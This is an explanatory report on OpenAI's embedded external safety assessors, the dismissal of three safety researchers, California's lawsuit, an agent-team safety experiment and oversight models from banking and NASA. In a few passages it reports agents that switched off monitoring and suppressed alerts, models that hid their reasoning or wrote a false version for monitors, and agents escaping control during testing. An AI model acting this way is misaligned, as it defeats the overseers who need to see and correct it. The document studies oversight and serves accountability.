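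The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had parted with the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a note of 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", meaning the open letter the researchers had published the day before. The research leaders did not describe the breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private, but they denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

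The researchers had been told different things, by their own accounts, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and Financial Express collected:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without examples, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
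- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied it.
- Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by mistake because her phone mixed the two inboxes. She said she told the executive at once.

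In their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a press report about new model architectures that would be harder to monitor. They mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said nobody at the company had ever raised the rumour with them.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. One point the two sides directly dispute is whether the rules were clear. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, Korbak may have broken a rule that did not exist when he acted. But that would not explain Wang's case, and the undisclosed breach could be one that any employee would recognise as wrong. thezvi, who clearly sides with the researchers, accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal.

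The damage to outside checking does not depend much on the answer. An employee who deals with METR now knows that a colleague in the same role lost his job, apparently over how he did that job, but does not know which message was the problem. The natural response is to say less. An assessor then gets the documents but isn't told when one of them is misleading.

The letter's most practical request was for OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". The letter also asked the company to keep its promise of embedded assessors and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, according to the Journal. The public note was more guarded about monitoring. It supported an industry-wide commitment that would include OpenAI, but didn't promise that the company would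 hold back alone. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the requests whether or not it meant it, so its sincerity would have to be judged by the rules themselves.

Good rules could fit on a page that lists what a safety researcher may share with a contracted assessor without asking, and names a person who must respond within a day to requests to share anything else. Before dismissing someone over contact with an assessor, OpenAI should give the reason in writing to the employee and to the board's safety committee. The committee could then check it without making it public.

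### What the embedded assessors may see

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described what the company's four outside assessors would do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connected the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

| Assessor | Task | Material it receives | Publication |
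|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings after redaction |
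| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected evaluations, safety case documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor training runs and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work proceeds |

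The tasks are well chosen. Transluce's task is perhaps the most useful for release checks. OpenAI bases its decisions partly on its own alignment evaluations, which outsiders have seldom been able to judge. If those evaluations miss a kind of deception, a clean result is weak evidence about the model. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

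Goodfire differs from the other assessors because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count for little as outside scrutiny.

The programme gives assessors much more time than OpenAI gave outsiders after the Hugging Face incident. Apollo's six people will have four months, and Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December. The investigation of the incident had three researchers on site for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered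 much less reliable than human researchers.

### Talking to staff

The limits on assessors' conversations are the weakest part of the programme. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to but may speak only to those OpenAI has selected, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

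A list of approved interviewees can leave out everyone who knows about a problem. Suppose 200 people work on a model, three of them know that a manager dismissed a serious alert, and OpenAI approves 20 people for interviews. If OpenAI chose the 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the three would be about 27%. OpenAI will not choose at random, and a careful company might well pick the people who know most. But Apollo's right to suggest names helps only a little, because Apollo does not know who saw the alert.

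For example, an assessor would need to speak to staff to learn why they let the suspicious test continue on 27 June, and these terms require OpenAI to agree first.

In one sense OpenAI has given its staff the clear rule that Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked for. Employees who are not on the list now know that they may not talk privately with an assessor. That removes some of the guessing, but it closes the route that a worried employee would most want to use. A better rule would let anyone contact an assessor about safety but control what they may hand over.

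OpenAI has some reason for caution, because its staff know trade secrets and an offhand remark may be wrong or out of date. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list and may ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally.

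### What the public will learn

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no fee, though OpenAI pays for the computing power. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee.

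Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since the most capable models are often internal and may already be running on the company's systems. The safety committee will receive the complete findings, so a bad result should at least reach people with authority over management, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on it.

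Transluce secured the right to explain the limits on its work, as did Apollo Research for *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, because a long list of refusals would embarrass the company more than most findings would. It also keeps readers from assuming that there was nothing to find because Transluce found nothing.

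### The gap from Altman's promise

Critics argue that this falls well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised on 12 September. Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that while he was still at OpenAI, he had watched outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Both men have a grievance against the company, so their view of its motives deserves some caution.

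Their reading of the terms is hard to dispute. Transluce, which has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access there is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally be able to use a developer's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assignment, on monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope. METR already had broader access at Anthropic.

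On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Nightingale is Von Arx's organisation, so its doubts are not a separate source of criticism. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

thezvi noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which may be a more important omission than any limit on their access. An outsider could do this check without using a model, by taking one release and tracing which tests the framework required, when they finished, who objected and who approved. The closest planned work is a second assessment of about eight weeks, which Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin in early 2027. It should include information on how test results affect release decisions, though they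 have not settled the details.

### Doubts among the staff

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version for the monitors. Some of the sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

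The report is good evidence that a serious argument is going on, but it doesn't reliably show how many people are on each side. Although two dozen sources is a lot for one article, the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than the rest.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed to the company's delay in pretraining.

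The Anthropic reply identifies the main problem with the report's proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use. A company that did this would avoid some misuse by customers but keep the risks of internal use. Without a launch, many release checks would have no occasion to happen, there might be no system card, and the public could learn almost nothing about the model. At OpenAI, Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models would apply to exactly the models that worried these employees. Checks before internal deployment would have to become as demanding as checks before a launch.

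### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company announced its assessors. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing.

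Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the figure came from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

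OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

OpenAI's account of its three early warnings will probably help the state show what was foreseeable. The company can answer that nobody had told the leaders in charge of incidents what other staff had seen. That may be true, but it also describes the weak oversight that Bonta alleges.

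The fines would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, and has named two OpenAI entities so far. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though it might count very differently, for example by misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is seeking court orders to change how the company works. An order could require an outside check of every test environment, or make OpenAI name the person who must stop a dangerous run. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask for internal messages about the June and July decisions, including the Slack messages that the embedded assessors cannot read.

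## What experiments and other industries show about dividing safety work

If California wins its case, a court may have to decide how OpenAI should organise its safety work, with little direct evidence to guide it. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on how an AI developer's staff divide this work. In the closest substitute, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used AI agents instead of people. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, then changed how the teams handled safety.

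All the subjects were copies of Anthropic's Claude models, so the results suggest hypotheses about human teams but do not test them. Unlike people, agents have no promotions to lose or colleagues to offend, and their training may make them keep more strictly to their assigned jobs.

### Teams of AI agents

In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers scored the program on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

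No program could meet both goals. To catch 95% of the cases it would have to treat at least 27 patients, and even without a single false alarm this would cost:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

A program that spent no more than $1,000 could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the sepsis cases, so the agents had to choose between limiting spending and catching cases. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

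The standard team had one manager agent and eight coding agents. The manager split the job into eight parts and handed them out, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers then tried several changes:

- Group chat: all nine agents shared a channel for questions and warnings.
- Review: a reviewer had to approve each part. In the safety version, the reviewer also had to consider the behaviour of the whole system and request changes over any safety concern. The reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager.
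- General responsibility: every coder had a duty to fix any safety problem it saw or, in another version, to report it to the manager.
- Safety document: before dividing the work, the manager wrote down what the whole system had to do to be safe.
- Safety lead: the manager put one coder in charge of the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file.
- Document and lead: the team had both.

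The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times with each of five models. The standard team scored lower than a single agent, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. The published differences imply that the Mythos Preview team caught fewer than one in six sepsis cases, while a single agent caught between 60% and 75%.

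In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. They had to keep misinformation to 5% of the list while attracting five million views, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The safety score was the share of the list free of misinformation. The table gives each arrangement's average gain over the standard team across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task, gain in points | News task, gain in points |
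|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Of the team arrangements, combining the document and the lead worked best on both tasks. Reviews did not reliably close the gap on either task, even when reviewers were told to think about safety. On the sepsis task, making every coder responsible did not help, and neither did sending concerns to the manager.

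The news task left little room for improvement. The test set contained only 45 genuine articles, so a full list of 50 could score at most 90%, and the standard teams already averaged 75%. Still, the lead alone made almost no difference on this task, which is a reason not to assume that naming a safety officer is enough.

The researchers also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as getting round sanctions. This time the lead was an ethics specialist outside the chain of command. With Opus 4.1, adding this specialist raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and also adding a safety document raised it further. Another Claude model graded the proposals, so these scores are less reliable than a count of missed patients.

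Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a Claude model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Among runs that were alike in these respects, the single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to four points. But the document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and probably just made each coder more cautious.

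The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the safety lead raised sepsis scores. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the testing and fixing, so runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage. Standard teams noticed harm in about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, and a safety lead can do little about harm that nobody measures.

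A higher safety score is also not always better, so someone still has to decide how much caution is worthwhile. A program that treats all 100 patients catches every case of sepsis but spends $4,000 on each patient. With Mythos Preview, teams with a safety lead scored about 19 points higher than the single agent, so the lead may have overcorrected.

The most useful hypothesis for human teams is that a reviewer who can object to one part is less effective than a person who must test the whole system and can change it. In the cyber tests of 2026, one company wrote the prompt and another built the network, and the danger came from the combination. A developer could test this hypothesis on its own staff by planting harmless faults that appear only when two teams' work is combined, then comparing how quickly groups with and without a named lead find them.

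### What people in these jobs report

Interviews can reveal pressures that AI agents do not face. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports semi-structured interviews with 17 people who red-team generative AI at various organisations. The interviewees described organisations that resisted their work or were slow to change. Some red teamers from vulnerable groups were marginalised, and subtle harms to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. Ren and colleagues recommend studying real users and red-teaming throughout development. The harm from OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, for example, depended on who was using the model.

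A wider review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), covers research since 2019 on staff who work on issues like fairness and privacy. They consistently reported being understaffed because senior managers prioritized hiring for products and models. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found more dedicated jobs but still a large staffing gap. Many practitioners made up for it by working beyond their formal roles, which contributed to burnout. They also had to fit their evaluations into timetables and budgets set by the developers or product teams, which often left them unrealistically little time.

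This suggests that the hurried test of GPT-4o in 2024 was an example of a common problem. But 17 interviews can show that an obstacle exists without showing how common it is, and people who volunteer for them may be unusually frustrated or committed. Fairness reviews also differ from tests for biological weapons, which can trigger a company's strictest rules. There seems to be no published interview study of safety staff at the leading AI developers. Journalists have interviewed many of them, but a researcher with a representative sample could also find out what goes well.

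### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have had longer than AI developers to work out how one group of specialists should criticise another's models. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money the bank could lose. If a model is wrong, the bank may find out only after making thousands of bad loans.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators on 17 April, calls for "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model, from development through to everyday use, and get it changed where necessary. Besides expertise, they need enough independence to stay objective and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. The previous guidance, from 2011, listed competence, incentives and influence. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily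 on it, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

Suppose a bank's developers build a model to estimate mortgage losses, using data only from years when house prices rose. A validator, who checks the model, needs expertise to spot the omission and independence to report it. If the developers refuse to test the model with falling prices, the validator also needs enough influence to restrict its use. By this standard, the model designers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had the expertise but too little influence. Google's assurance testers have independence, but it is less clear how much influence they have over a launch.

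Regulators let a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider closer monitoring or limits on use. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for limited releases, but it would need to define "urgent" strictly, since OpenAI, for example, might have considered Google's May 2024 conference an urgent business need.

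The guidance partly supports both sides in the argument over OpenAI's merger of safety and research. The regulators write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation's structure, but they also warn about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. The two groups can therefore share a manager, but the company has to show that the checks are still rigorous.

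In 2012, a year after regulators issued the earlier guidance, traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office built up positions that lost billions of dollars. The bank had the right offices and committees, but some of the people in them lacked the independence, experience or tools to do the work. The bank's own investigation found that the Chief Investment Office's risk committee had met infrequently and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. A new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions. The bank had also approved a new risk model that underestimated the possible losses. Staff calculated the model's results on spreadsheets, and an internal review found the process prone to error.

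Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the current guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI from it because the technology is new and changing quickly. An AI developer can borrow the principle of effective challenge, but the guidance does not provide rules for language models.

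A bank's validator can also check a model's predictions against how many borrowers later failed to repay. An AI safety team that predicts a low chance of catastrophe would get such data only if catastrophes occurred, so a weak test can go unnoticed for much longer. The independence of the people who design the test therefore matters more for AI than for mortgages.

### NASA's technical authority

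The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The investigation board found that NASA's human spaceflight organisation had put cost and schedule ahead of safety. Warwick's FlightGlobal article on the report quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

In a recommendation published by Spaceflight Now, the board called for an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards. Only this authority could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

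Suppose a part fails to meet its standard two weeks before launch. A programme manager who can grant an exception has to weigh the risk against a launch date they promised to meet. If a separate authority decides on exceptions, the manager has to persuade engineers who lose nothing if the date slips. The manager can still argue, perhaps correctly, that the standard is too strict.

At an AI developer, the equivalent of an exception would be launching before a test is finished, or with results from an earlier checkpoint. An authority of this kind could also decide what counts as an anomaly. Someone with no stake in finishing OpenAI's cyber test might have classified the alert of 27 June 2026 as an anomaly and required an investigation.

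The Columbia board wanted lasting changes because it had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone, which could fade with the shock of the accident, would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The same doubt applies to the promises AI developers made after the summer of 2026, most of which their own managers can withdraw.

NASA later set up technical authorities, but pressure to keep to a plan continued. In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. The test flight was meant to last eight days, but the astronauts stayed for months. A NASA-appointed investigation team concluded that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns, Aerospace America reported in February 2026. The team also criticised "overly risk-tolerant" leadership, according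 to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

Starliner shows that schedule pressure can persist two decades after a reform, but it does not prove that the technical authority failed, since NASA eventually brought the capsule home without its crew. The finding about fatigue may be the most relevant to AI, because reviewers who consider a new model every two weeks, as Google's may have had to in the autumn of 2026, could tire of raising the same objection.

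### Security specialists inside development teams

NASA's remedy was to move technical judgement away from the programme. Some software companies do nearly the opposite with security by placing a specialist inside each development team. The specialist hears about a design before anyone writes the code. If a planned feature would store passwords in a readable log, for example, the team can change the plan instead of rewriting a finished product. A safety researcher working beside a reinforcement learning team could similarly notice a task that rewards cheating before the model trains on it.

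One risk is that specialists come to share the team's deadline and assumptions. Another is that the rest of the team leaves security to them and stops looking for problems. A company can reduce the first risk by having a separate security manager decide the specialists' pay and promotion. The second is harder to prevent, and it resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the agent teams.

There is little evidence that this arrangement works, and there seems to be no good study of how the number of security flaws changes when specialists join development teams. *Secure Scrum* (2015) describes an experiment on a related idea, building security tasks into Scrum, a common method of planning software work in short cycles. Three student teams wrote software, and the one using Secure Scrum produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities than the other two, which produced 18 and 12. It was also less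 productive than the team with 18. Because only one team used the method, the difference could easily reflect the students' ability. The method was also meant for teams without deep security knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of a specialist.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) examined published software packages and found that those with better security practices had more reported vulnerabilities. This does not mean that good practices cause flaws, because careful owners may find more of the flaws they have. For example, if one package has 20 flaws and its careless owners find five, while another has ten and its careful owners find eight, the safer package will have more reported vulnerabilities. The researchers called for better data and controls for other explanations.

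AI developers face the same problem when they measure their safety teams. If a company places safety researchers in its training teams and the number of recorded incidents then doubles, the models may be getting worse or the researchers may be finding more. Planting faults, as suggested for testing human teams, would help too, because the company would know how many there were to find.

### Three lines of defence

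*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes combining responsibility close to the work with independent checks. The three lines are managers, risk specialists and internal auditors. The EU Code divides the work in much the same way, but Schuett gives more detail on who would do each job at an AI developer.

The managers who run research and products are responsible for the risks. At a research company, responsibility starts with the researcher who leads a project and rises to an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility among several executives, because each may feel less responsible.

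The specialists include the risk management team and lawyers who advise without making the decision. They write policies, train staff and measure whether the managers' precautions work. A chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process. Schuett argued that companies should generally not give the specialists' role to their technical safety teams, because such teams rarely considered themselves responsible for risk management. That may be less true now that safety teams write formal reports on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

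Internal auditors report to the board of directors and are independent of management. They can examine a single model, hire a red team to look for missed risks, or check whether staff follow the company's policies. This last check would cover what OpenAI's four outside assessors did not. An external auditor could also do it, but Schuett points out that outsiders may lack context or access to sensitive information, and that their audits usually cover only one point in time.

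OpenAI has some of these pieces. Stelling and colleagues scored it 75% for its rules on who decides whether to deploy a model, though they wanted more clarity about when it makes and revisits those decisions. They scored it zero for a management risk committee that meets regularly. That seems a little harsh, since the Safety Advisory Group does part of such a committee's work, but reviewing individual models is different from monitoring the company's risks all year.

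The main objection to the three lines of defence model is that nobody has shown that it reduces harm. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisations followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helps companies control their risks. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did. But an audit may reassure managers without reducing the actual risk.

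Another objection is that the specialists are often either too close to the people they check or too ignorant of the work to challenge them. This is a particular problem for AI developers because the people best able to question a new training method are usually other researchers at the same company, who may own shares in it and hope to join the team they are reviewing. A risk officer from a bank would be more independent but might not understand the answer to a technical question. The best available compromise is probably to recruit experienced researchers as checkers and keep them in the role long enough that they do not depend on their former managers for their next job.

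Critics also warn that several layers of checking can create false confidence. Schuett quotes two critics, Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The agent teams behaved much like this when every coder was responsible for safety. Schuett answers that clear roles can expose gaps, including risks that each team wrongly assumes another is handling. This is plausible, but only if one person has to confirm each check, because three signatures on the same form would not have closed the internet connection in Irregular's test environment.

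The checkers also depend on information from the people they check. Specialists may not realise that they see only what managers choose to show them. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing their own samples. For example, they could select one model at random and compare its training logs, test records and messages about its launch, rather than ask the capability team for its test results.

People in other industries often complain that internal audits come too late. An annual audit would be nearly useless for stopping a bad AI release, because the developer may have replaced the AI model several times by then. Schuett considers lateness a fault of particular audit departments rather than of the organizational model. An AI developer could test that claim by having its auditors follow one release from the first checkpoint to the launch decision, and giving them the right to report to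 the board before anyone approves the release.
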